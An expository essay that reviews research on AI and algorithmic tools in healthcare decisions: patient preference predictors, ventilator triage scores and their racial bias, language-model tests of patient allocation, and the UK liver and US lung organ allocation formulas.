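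The second design is meant to fill that gap. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggest fine-tuning a large language model (training it further) on text by or about the individual patient. This text could include emails, health records, questionnaires, recorded interviews and, with permission, social media posts. The doctor then describes the situation and asks the model what this patient would prefer. A hospital could run the model on its own computers so that private material would not have to leave the hospital.

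Such a model can also give reasons for its prediction. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email in which a man called John writes about a friend's father who could no longer communicate after a stroke, and says that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. The email might not be what produced the prediction, since the reasons a language model gives can have little to do with how it reached its answer. But the family can check that John wrote the email and argue about what he meant.

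A program could predict either the choice a patient would have stated or the one that best fits her deeper values. A patient with a morbid fear of needles, for example, might have refused an intravenous drug that would have served everything she cared about. Earp and colleagues want the predictor to follow her deeper values. That seems right for the patient, but it makes the predictor harder to test, because the existing studies check predictions against the choices people state. They would count a prediction in favour of the drug as an error.

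### What researchers have tested

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes the first working predictor based on machine learning. The researchers used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer detail about personal preferences. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups five times. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

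Beating the partners is an achievement, but 70.6% accuracy is only slightly above the 68% in the older review of surrogates, and about three in ten predictions were wrong. The score is also hard to judge without knowing what share of people wanted CPR. If 65% did, a program that answered yes for everyone would be right 65% of the time. And a view about CPR, given by someone well enough to complete a survey, is quite different from a view about another week on a ventilator.

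Language models have reached similar scores on other tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 a sample of a person's choices between treatments, and it predicted the person's other choices with 70.5% accuracy. In another of the paper's experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Models newer than GPT-4 may do better, but the plateau suggests that more examples of the same kind may not help much.

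Earp and colleagues put more weight on a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each from the transcript. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, while surrogates' accuracy is the share of answers they get right. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, a simulation that does 85% as well is right 68% of the time, the same as the average for surrogates.

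*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is more discouraging. It compared simulated people with their human counterparts across many subjects and found that the simulations captured individuals only minimally better than "empty personas", which had no personal information. The simulations were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. A program like this could seem to describe the woman while mostly describing an average person.

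The work closest to clinical practice is a study by Nolan and colleagues, described in *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, in which language models received the values of 50 simulated patients who could not speak for themselves and recommended treatment. This tests whether a model can apply values already written down, which is useful but different from discovering them. Ahmad (2025), at the University of Washington, asks in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* what fairness would require of such systems, but reports no trial of one.

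None of these language-model studies compared a prediction with what a real intensive care patient had chosen. Earp and colleagues outline a closer test, in which researchers would find people about to lose capacity, predict their preferences from earlier data alone, and compare the predictions with what the patients said shortly before losing it and, if they recovered, afterwards. Even then, serious illness may have changed the patients by the time they answer again.

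### Is a good guess enough?

Funer and Hempeler, in *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making*, object that even a much more accurate predictor would reconstruct "probabilities, not authorship". They hold that a decision made for someone else is legitimate when it rests on the will that person formed and expressed, and that a program's answer does not rest on that will, even if it happens to be the same. The objection applies most clearly to CareDecider, which treats a woman as a member of a congregation, but they mean it to cover personalized predictors too.

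Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether Grandpa would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody understands why. They also point out that doctors would consult the predictor only when the patient can no longer make decisions. Their reply is fair as far as it goes, because the daughter's guess is not her mother's decision either. But the objection still gives a reason to put anything the mother actually said about her care ahead of any inference by software or by her daughter.

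Given that order, the personalized predictor would be most useful when the woman has left hints about her wishes scattered over thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. If she left a clear statement, someone can read it, and if she left nothing relevant, the model has little to go on except what it learned from other people. Nobody has shown how many patients leave such scattered hints.

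Funer and Hempeler also worry that prediction could displace advance care planning, the conversations and documents in which people make decisions about their future care while they still can. They would allow prediction at most as a secondary aid when nothing else can guide the decision. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of promoting advance directives have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning brings care closer to patients' goals. But much of what Baumann and colleagues describe is a failure to pass on, open or correctly interpret existing documents. A hospital could start to fix that by making its own files reliably searchable.

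The two sides come closest to agreeing on a proposal by Ballantyne and Style, in which the software drafts a directive and the person corrects it while still well. Even if the draft is a statistical guess, the directive becomes her own once she has read and changed it. Researchers could also use her corrections to measure directly how often the software was wrong.

### When illness changes the person

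Someone who says they could not bear to live without the use of their legs may turn out to be mistaken. In Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, the bioethicist Rebecca Weintraub Brendel notes that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it. Ahmad uses the term "frozen self" for the danger that a system presents outdated values as current ones, and suggests dating each statement and updating the record. That works while the patient can still talk, but the record cannot capture a change of mind that would come only after months of living with a disability.

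Not all patients adapt, either. *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome* found that patients treated for severe brain illness mainly approved of their treatment afterwards if they had recovered well. Prince and colleagues would therefore consider both the patient's predicted preference and her likely future wellbeing, especially when she is predicted to refuse life support.

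### Relief for the family, or pressure

Surrogates often find these decisions distressing. A prediction might relieve a daughter of the feeling that everything depends on her, but it could also lead to her being overruled. In Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues describe a family deciding about a breathing hole in the neck and a feeding tube. They fear that relatives and doctors would find a direct, numerical answer hard to resist. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) found that surrogates liked the idea of such predictions but thought they should decide how to use them.

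Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional unless the patient had asked for it, and would leave responsibility with people. They hope that relatives who disagree with the software might notice if they are acting on their own fears or finances. But if the tool is optional, the people it could help most may not use it. A daughter who feels sure of her mother's wishes has little reason to consult it, even if she is wrong.

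The case for a predictor is stronger when there is no family, as with the 78-year-old woman with dementia whose doctors knew of nobody who could speak for her, because it would not compete with anyone else's account of what the patient wanted. However, it might also have very little information about the patient to use.

### Two kinds of mistake

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a program's errors lean towards stopping life support or continuing it. In a group of 100 patients, half might want to continue. One program wrongly advises stopping for 25 patients and wrongly advises continuing for 5. Another wrongly advises stopping for 5 and continuing for 25. Both are 70% accurate, but following the first program's advice would end life support for 20 more patients who wanted to live.

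Ahmad argues that training should penalise mistakes towards death more heavily, because they are irreversible, while doctors and families can review a mistake towards treatment. The effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that the woman would refuse further ventilation, S the harm of stopping against her wishes, and C the harm of continuing against them. Stopping does less expected harm only if:

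p > S / (S + C)

If wrongly stopping treatment is as bad as wrongly continuing it, the threshold for advising doctors to stop it is a 50% probability that the patient would have wanted that. If wrongly stopping is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. A predictor that is right about 70% of the time will seldom justify that much confidence, so most of its advice would be to continue treatment.

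How much worse one mistake is than the other is a value judgement on which people will differ. Weeks of unwanted treatment do harm, even if somebody can stop the treatment later. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated depending on a breathing tube as equal to or worse than death.

The same review reports that the care orders in patients' records matched their expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time, so those orders would mislead a model trained on them. The model's errors might also differ by race. Black patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, partly because of mistrust and partly because their preferences differ. Ahmad warns that forcing a program to recommend such orders at equal rates would override real differences in preference,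 while copying the records would preserve the effects of mistrust.

### A prediction in time for the decision

No hospital has adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years since the idea first appeared. *Patient preference predictors revisited* attributes this to developers copying the advance directive, so that their predictors produce a few broad preferences and apply them in every setting. This design seems to be only part of the reason. The first machine-learning version dates from 2025, so for most of those years hospitals had little to adopt, and they could reasonably hesitate over a predictor that is wrong three times in ten.

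The complaint about design is still a good one, and is easiest to see in neurointensive care. After a severe brain injury, some decisions come within hours and others after weeks. Göcking, Gloeckler and colleagues (2023), in *A case for preference-sensitive decision timelines to aid shared decision-making*, propose mapping the points during treatment at which a patient's preferences should affect what happens next. A prediction that a patient would refuse CPR does not settle whether the family should agree to a feeding tube in the second week. By then the prognosis has changed, and the family needs to know what sort of life the patient would accept and how long they would be willing to wait for something better.

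Timing is a particular difficulty for the personalized predictor. In a small American study that Baumann and colleagues include, staff discovered 9 of 26 directives between one and twelve days after the patient reached intensive care, even though those documents were already written. To build a model from a patient's letters, someone would have to find the letters, settle who may read them and test the result. A person could arrange all this in advance, but those who did would probably be much the same people who write directives. The woman with pneumonia did neither, and her time-limited trial leaves her daughter only a few days to find out what she can.

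## How would a machine ration beds and ventilators?

So far, the only question about the 82-year-old woman's ventilator has been whether it is right for her. In a shortage, someone else may need it too, and staff must triage. National triage systems differ, but according to *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, they all put the greater good first and balance it with individual needs. That still leaves a programmer with many decisions to make.

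### Two patients and one ventilator

Ethicists usually start from the aims listed in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026): maximising benefit, treating people equally and giving priority to the worst off. Each aim can produce more than one rule. Suppose the woman and a man of 35 both need the last free ventilator, and he arrived an hour before her. The ventilator would raise her chance of survival from 5% to 50%, and his from 30% to 60%. If they survive, she can expect to live another 6 years and he another 40.

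| Rule | Who gets the ventilator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most lives saved | The woman | It adds 45 percentage points to her chance of survival and 30 to his |
| Most life-years saved | The man | It adds 12 expected years for him (0.30 × 40) and 2.7 for her (0.45 × 6) |
| Worst-off first (the sickest) | The woman | She is more likely to die without it |
| Worst-off first (the shortest life so far) | The man | He is 35 |
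| First come, first served | The man | He arrived first |
| Lottery | Either | Each has an equal chance |

Even the goal of saving the most lives is harder to encode than it seems. Triage scores usually rank patients by their chance of survival with treatment, which would put the man first. But across 100 such pairs, 80 people would survive if the women were ventilated, and only 65 if the men were. Ranking by survival with treatment does save the most lives when nobody could survive without a ventilator, which is roughly what the pandemic protocols assumed.

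### Organ-failure scores in the pandemic

American states have plans called crisis standards of care for disasters that overwhelm their hospitals. All of them give priority to the patients most likely to survive rather than those who arrive first, as Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) explain in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*. The plans estimate survival using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six measurements: blood oxygen, blood pressure, platelets, bilirubin (for the liver), creatinine (for the kidneys) and the Glasgow Coma Scale. The total runs from 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning worse organ failure.

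Protocols then sort the scores into priority tiers. Miller and colleagues applied three widely copied systems to the records of 111,885 intensive care stays:

| Where the system was developed | Scores with highest priority | Scores with lowest priority | Stays in the highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 12 or more | 68% |
| New York | 0–7 | 12 or more | 83% |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 15 or more | 88% |

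A patient with 7 points would be in the top tier in New York and Maryland but not in Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also lower the priority of some patients with serious chronic illnesses.

Because most patients fall into the top tier, the tie-breaker may decide more cases than the score. New York's 2015 guidelines use a lottery for adults in the same tier. The original Pennsylvania framework favoured the younger age group and used a lottery only if patients were in the same age group. If the woman and the man were in the same tier, she would have an even chance under New York's guidelines, but the Pennsylvania framework would choose him because he is in a younger age group.

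### Taking a ventilator from someone who is using it

New York's guidelines also cover patients who are already on a ventilator. Staff reassess them after 48 and 120 hours, and may take the ventilator from a patient who is doing badly and give it to one with a better outlook. This resembles a time-limited trial, except that a patient could lose the ventilator while it was still helping, because someone else would probably benefit more. If withdrawing treatment is morally the same as withholding it, having started first gives the patient no special claim. But many people who accept that view when a treatment is failing might reject it when the treatment is still helping.

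Reallocation can also be illegal. In 2022 Germany barred doctors from reallocating treatment that a patient was already receiving and still needed. The country's constitutional court struck the law down in 2025 because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The ruling did not settle whether reallocation is right.

Miller and colleagues cite evidence that a patient's SOFA score can change enough within hours to reverse a triage decision. If staff followed software that recalculated the score every hour, they might have to take a ventilator from a patient who had received it that morning. Removing it would probably kill that patient, while the expected benefit to the next one would be based on a small and possibly temporary difference in scores. Fixed reassessment times reduce this risk but don't make the score more accurate.

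### The same score, a different risk

Miller and colleagues also used records from 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015 to check whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same risk of death. In the top tier of the Pennsylvania system, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. The gap was also 1.1 percentage points in the other two systems. SOFA therefore overestimated the risk for Black patients relative to white patients.

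To equalise the risk, the researchers had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by two points. By that standard, in a shortage severe enough to limit care to the top tier, the Pennsylvania system would have wrongly passed over Black patients in 15.6% of their stays. In a mild shortage the figure was 2.3%, but this was more than half of the Black patients the system would have excluded. An audit that compared only the shares of Black and white patients in the top tier could have missed the problem, because they were almost the same (66.9% and 68.0%).

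Creatinine probably explains part of the difference, since Black patients have higher average levels than white patients with the same kidney function. Age may also explain some of it, because the Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average and the 15.6% figure does not adjust for that. But the disparity persisted in a separate analysis that accounted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. A protocol that ignores age would make the same error whatever the cause.

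Other studies had similar findings. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths in every group, most noticeably among African American and Hispanic patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that, among 2,320 people with the disease, Black patients were more likely than white patients to score 6 or more, which would have denied them top priority in Pennsylvania. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients with COVID-19, but no significant difference in deaths.

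### Adding age to the score

A more recent proposal is to add age. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 adults who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals during the pandemic. They built their model on patients from the Chicago area and tested it on patients from around St. Louis. In the test group, SOFA had an AUROC of 0.54 and New York's three tiers had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance (0.5). SOFA does much better across general intensive care, but triage involves ranking people who are all sick enough to need life support.

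Adding age raised the AUROC to 0.62, which is still poor. The new score is:

SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

Age alone would give the woman 16.6 points and the man 4.4. She would get the ventilator only if his SOFA score were more than 12 points higher than hers.

The case for including age is that SOFA alone overestimated the risk of death for younger patients and underestimated it for older ones. It predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. For those over 80 it predicted 14%, and 31% died. However, Hermsen and colleagues counted discharge to a hospice as a death, and doctors and families may stop treatment sooner when a patient is old. Some of the extra recorded deaths could therefore reflect decisions to stop treatment, and including age in the new score would make those deaths a reason to withhold treatment from other older patients.

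Adding age also did little to correct the racial error. In the test group, 12.0% of life-support episodes among Black patients ended in death. SOFA predicted 13.6%, and SOFA with age predicted 13.4%. The proposal would also reverse recent policy, because many states removed age from their protocols after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights.

Miller and colleagues describe another possible reform, in which hospitals reserve some ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and triage each group separately. In 2025, an international team updated the organ score as SOFA-2, with new thresholds for the same six organ systems. Better thresholds may improve the forecast, but they don't settle whether age should count or how to break ties. Hospitals also have little experience of using these rules. None of the 22 hospitals in Hermsen and colleagues' study activated its crisis standards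 or ran out of ventilators.

### Language models choosing between patients

A language model could read a whole case and choose a patient without using a score. Gandhi and Balas (2026) tested this in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, using 30,618 forced choices by a GPT-5 chat model. The choices concerned services such as clinic appointments, home monitoring and grants, not intensive care beds. The prompt described both patients as having the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, so they differed only in their social and demographic details.

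Those details strongly affected the model's choices. With everything else equal, it had an estimated 81% chance of choosing an Indigenous patient over a white one, and a 66% chance of choosing a Black patient over a white one. It had a 31% chance of choosing a patient with a high-status job over an hourly worker, and a 32% chance of choosing a major donor over a non-donor. Whether a patient was 30 or 60 made no significant difference. The model also chose the patient listed first in 77% of cases.

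The racial preference is in the opposite direction to SOFA's error. Some people would defend it as a correction for disadvantage, much like reserving ventilators, although nobody had decided to make a correction or set its size. No theory of justice supports favouring the patient whose name comes first.

Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, gave four models a choice between two patients with slightly different odds of successful treatment. They then added one sentence of social information, for example that the patient with the lower odds was a caregiver. Information about caring duties or low income tended to shift the models' choices towards that patient, even though their instructions were to focus on clinical factors. When the sentence described one patient as younger and the other as older, the models tended to favour the younger one. The patients'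 sex made no meaningful difference. The effects shrank as the gap in expected benefit grew.

In half of the 32 comparisons, the size of the shift also differed significantly depending on whether the model could see its own earlier answer. A hospital system that updates a patient's file and queries the model again could therefore get a different recommendation without any new clinical facts. Neither study varied patients' disability status, although disability was one of the main grounds for legal complaints about the pandemic protocols.

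Models may behave differently when they can leave the choice to chance. Hosseini and colleagues tested 19 configurations of 12 models on a choice between two kidney patients, one of whom had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without that history. Models with step-by-step reasoning switched on did so only 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the rest. Most configurations nearly always chose at random, even though they agreed that the patient was responsible for the behaviour. That is a respectable position, and close to New York's lottery. The result suggests that a model's apparent values depend partly on whether the study offers a lottery. Gandhi and Balas did not offer one.

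A second model added as a checker may not help much if it is overloaded. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulated the allocation of hospital beds with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, using pairs of patients who differed in one demographic detail. A single model treated the two patients differently in 6.9% of pairs and a team of nine agents did so in 6.1%, not a significant improvement. The team's auditors missed 18% of the biased outcomes when they had time to review every case, and 44% when they did not. Most of the extra misses were cases that no auditor had reviewed. Putting the riskiest cases first raised the share reviewed from 66% to 92%.

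### Triage agents with a medic's values

The American military has tried making the value choice explicit. DARPA (2022), its research agency, launched the In the Moment programme to develop algorithms that decide as trusted people would in situations with no agreed right answer. The first phase dealt with battlefield triage. DARPA (2023) planned a second phase on mass casualties, but that phase is now about cybersecurity, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) by Kitware, one of the companies that built the programme's agents.

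Researchers first measure how a medic makes decisions. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (2025), Cohn, Bixler and colleagues use questionnaires and short scenarios, each designed to bring out one attribute, such as how strongly the medic puts saving the most lives ahead of treating the worst injury. They estimate that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 scenario questions per person, but they use fewer and fill in the gaps statistically, so the profiles are approximate.

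The agent then has to match the profile. In a method from Kitware that Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Steerable Pluralism*, a language model scores every option on each attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the target. Suppose a medic's target is 0.8 for "merit focus" (how much patients' moral responsibility for the situation counts) and 0.2 for "affiliation focus" (how much it counts that they belong to the medic's own unit). The model scores treating patient X first at 0.9 and 0.5, and treating patient Y first at 0.2 and 0.2. The distances from the target are:

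X: √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32

Y: √(0.6² + 0²) = 0.60

The program treats X first. Anyone can inspect the scores and see which value determined the choice, an advantage over asking a model for a verdict. Adams and colleagues tested the method on general moral questions, not triage, but Kitware describes triage agents that divide the work in a similar way.

Changing the target can reverse the decision. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), which sets the target through written instructions, an agent chooses to treat a thief over the less injured person who tried to stop the thief. When its designers instruct it to value "moral desert" highly, it chooses the other person.

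In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues showed 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, decisions by three agents: one matched to the participant's own profile, one badly matched and one unadjusted. Participants trusted agents more when the decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was weak (0.23), so the match explained only about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either the matched or the unadjusted agent, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. They could not keep the decision for themselves in that comparison, so the 85% doesn't show how often they would delegate if they had the choice.

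Trust is also an odd measure of success in triage. A medic who favours soldiers from the same unit may well trust a program that does the same, but wounded people from outside that unit would have no reason to trust it. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a program that accurately copied some medics' values could break the law.

### What a hospital would gain and lose

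Consistency is the best argument for automating triage. A fixed formula gives two patients with the same readings the same priority, no matter who is on duty or how tired they are. The language models tested so far lack this consistency, because changing the order of names or adding one sentence can change their answers.

Speed is a weaker argument for automation. *How Will AI Shape the Future of Pandemic Response?* predicts that machine learning will provide rapid, objective estimates of risk, but a nurse can add up six SOFA scores in seconds, and waiting for the blood tests takes longer. Automation might also spare staff some distress. Prince and colleagues cite evidence that rationing without clear criteria contributes to moral distress and burnout. Clear written criteria could provide much of the same relief without software, especially if the person applying them is not treating either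 patient, as in New York's guidelines.

*The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, however, warns that systems acting across several patients may build in bias or make contentious choices about who comes first. SOFA tiers already do both, although they look like plain arithmetic. Doctors also misjudge patients, but their errors differ and may partly cancel out, whereas hospitals that use the same flawed score will all disadvantage the same groups of people.

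A formula also cannot make an exception for something that nobody recorded. Miller and colleagues counted missing measurements as zero, the score for a healthy organ, and Hermsen and colleagues did the same for anything staff had never measured. They reasoned that clinicians in a real emergency would also have to use whatever data they had. Under that rule, a man with a failing liver whose blood nobody has tested appears healthier than he is and moves up the queue. A doctor at the bedside might notice his yellow skin and suspect liver failure, but the program would still score his liver as zero.

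## What do the algorithms that allocate organs show?

Transplant services use their allocation rules every day, whereas none of the hospitals in Hermsen and colleagues' study had to use its triage rules. When a donor's liver or lungs become available, a computer ranks the waiting patients by a formula, and staff offer the organ to the hospital treating the top patient. If the surgeon there turns it down, the offer goes to the next patient on the list. Several years of results and corrections are now available for two national formulas, one British and one American.

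### The British liver score

Before 2018, a donated liver in the UK went first to the local transplant centre, which usually gave it to its sickest patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the replacement, which ranks adults across the country by a Transplant Benefit Score. For each patient, statistical models estimate the chance of being alive at every point in the next five years, once with the liver on offer and once without a transplant. The area under each of these curves is the number of days the patient can expect to live in that period. The score is the difference:

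Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

No score can be higher than 1,826, the number of days in five years. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 facts about the patient that go into the calculation, including age, blood results and the size of any tumour, and six about the donor. The policy also includes a lottery for each donor, in which the computer has a 90% chance of choosing the main list and a 10% chance of choosing a list of people with certain less common conditions, whom it ranks by waiting time.

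The score covers only part of the liver supply. The most urgent patients have priority under separate rules, and livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 transplants in the first seven and a half years. A little over a third used livers that a centre had accepted for a patient selected using the score.

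### Why five years favours older patients

Suppose a woman of 30 would live 3 years without a transplant and 25 with one, while a man of 65 would live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant would give her 22 extra years and him 11. If the formula counts only the first five years, her gain is 2 years and his is 4, so he gets the liver.

The real score gives much the same results. Researchers applied it to 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, using synthetic data for some details. The two age groups below had equally severe liver disease by the usual British measure.

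| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same in both groups, because most recipients of any age live for most of the five years, so nearly all of the difference in scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude that the formula mostly measures how soon a patient will die without a new liver, although it was promoted mainly for also counting the benefit after a transplant.

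NHS Blood and Transplant ran its own simulation before the launch, with similar results. It replayed the allocation of livers in 2013 under different rules. Under the existing system, 93 patients died waiting or became too ill for a transplant. That number fell to 48 whether patients were ranked by need alone or by benefit. Total expected years of survival were only 1.4% higher under the benefit rule than under the need rule.

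A patient group warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The developers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. According to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, citing a BBC report, patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than those over 60, and the gap later grew to more than 200 days. Narayanan and colleagues retell the Financial Times' account of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who discovered the score by accident and found that her doctors could not override it and she had no way to appeal. Some of the younger Edinburgh patients did reach high scores, but many needed far more severe disease to get there than older patients did. A liver specialist therefore overstated the problem in telling the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for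 priority, however ill.

Counting benefit over a longer period might not put young patients far ahead. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who did and did not have transplants, over a period long enough to show gains of more than six years. The average gain was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 at 30 to 49, 6.3 at 50 to 69 and 3.7 from 70 upwards. This study also stopped counting at a fixed point, which leaves out some of the benefit to the young. Even so, its two middle groups gained about equally, whereas the British score gives older patients nearly twice as many points.

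The waiting-list records may introduce another error. Patients often get a transplant and leave the list just as they become dangerously ill, so the records seldom show how long they would have lived without one. If this happened more often to younger patients, the model would overestimate how long they can safely wait.

### Cancer that seemed to prolong life

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to The Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues added liver cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and found that this lowered their chance of being offered a liver. The model typically predicted that a patient with one small tumour would live about twice as long without a transplant as the same patient with no tumour.

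The formula used separate models for patients with and without cancer, each fitted to a different group. Doctors list many cancer patients because of the tumour, while their livers still work fairly well, so these patients may survive longer on the list. That would reflect who joins the list rather than any protective effect of the tumour. Because the models were separate, no single number in either would have revealed the problem. Attia and colleagues found it by changing one fact about a patient and seeing how the score changed.

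Because of the error, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years (excluding a suspension during the pandemic). They were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 22% to 106%).

Raj and colleagues replied in The Lancet. According to a reader's comment beneath Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Raj's group said that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The first point may justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but it does not explain why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen that patient's life.

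The claim about deaths has support. Allen, Taylor and colleagues evaluated the scheme's first two years for NHS Blood and Transplant in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They found that fewer patients died waiting and that survival after transplantation had not worsened. The longer record is less impressive. Before the scheme, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12%, partly because of the pandemic. The scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one, so even the early improvement might not be due to the formula.

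### Slow repairs

NHS Blood and Transplant had re-estimated the models in October 2022, before the letter appeared, partly to correct the problem with cancer. In May 2023 it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer models. Neither change altered the five-year horizon. Earlier, in September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes had accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which for eight days altered how many patients appeared on the list for an offer.

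A review committee has since proposed a larger redesign. In *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to the draft, the charity PSC Support welcomes a score based on need, an end to the use of age as an unadjusted factor, an appeals process, and a public calculator for patients to check their own scores. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. It also complains that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. In *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025), Manas reports that the review is complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the Lancet letter, will help lead the work of putting it into practice.

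A score based on need would resemble the one the UK abandoned in 2018, though it would apply nationally and could include quality of life. Adopting it would also mean no longer trying to count what happens after the transplant, but on the simulation's figures, very little would be lost.

### The American lung score

The US system adds points together instead of subtracting one prediction from another. HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees transplantation, dates the Lung Composite Allocation Score to March 2023. Valapour describes how the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules, set the weights through several rounds of an exercise that inferred people's priorities from their choices. The Amsterdam system in intensive care got its weights in a similar way. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives a revised set, in force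 from May 7, 2026:

| Component | Maximum points before | Maximum points now |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies and height, in equal parts) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
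| Short distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

The urgency points rise steeply near death. If D is the number of days a candidate can expect to live in the next 365 without a transplant, the points are:

23.61 × (25^(1 − D/365) − 1) / 24

Someone expected to live for six months gets 3.9 of the 23.61 points, while someone about to die gets nearly all of them. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line: 23.61 × (days expected out of 1,826) / 1,826.

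The table compares two invented adults, Ana and Ben. Ana is in intensive care, 800 nautical miles from the donor. She has blood type O and can expect 150 days of life in the next year without a transplant, and 1,200 days in the five years after one. Ben is at home on oxygen, 50 nautical miles from the donor. He has blood type A and can expect 320 days without a transplant and 1,400 after one. The table leaves out the other factors, on which they score the same.

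| Points | Ana, old weights | Ben, old weights | Ana, new weights | Ben, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 5.9 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Survival after transplant | 16.4 | 19.2 | 15.5 | 18.1 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Distance | 7.7 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 14.7 |
| Total | 35.0 | 29.8 | 32.6 | 33.6 |

The lungs go to Ana under the old weights but to Ben under the new ones, although neither patient's health has changed. OPTN raised the maximum for distance from 10 points to 15 and also replaced the distance scale with one that falls more steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles. Living nearer now gives Ben an advantage of about 8 points, which exceeds Ana's advantage of about 5 points for greater urgency.

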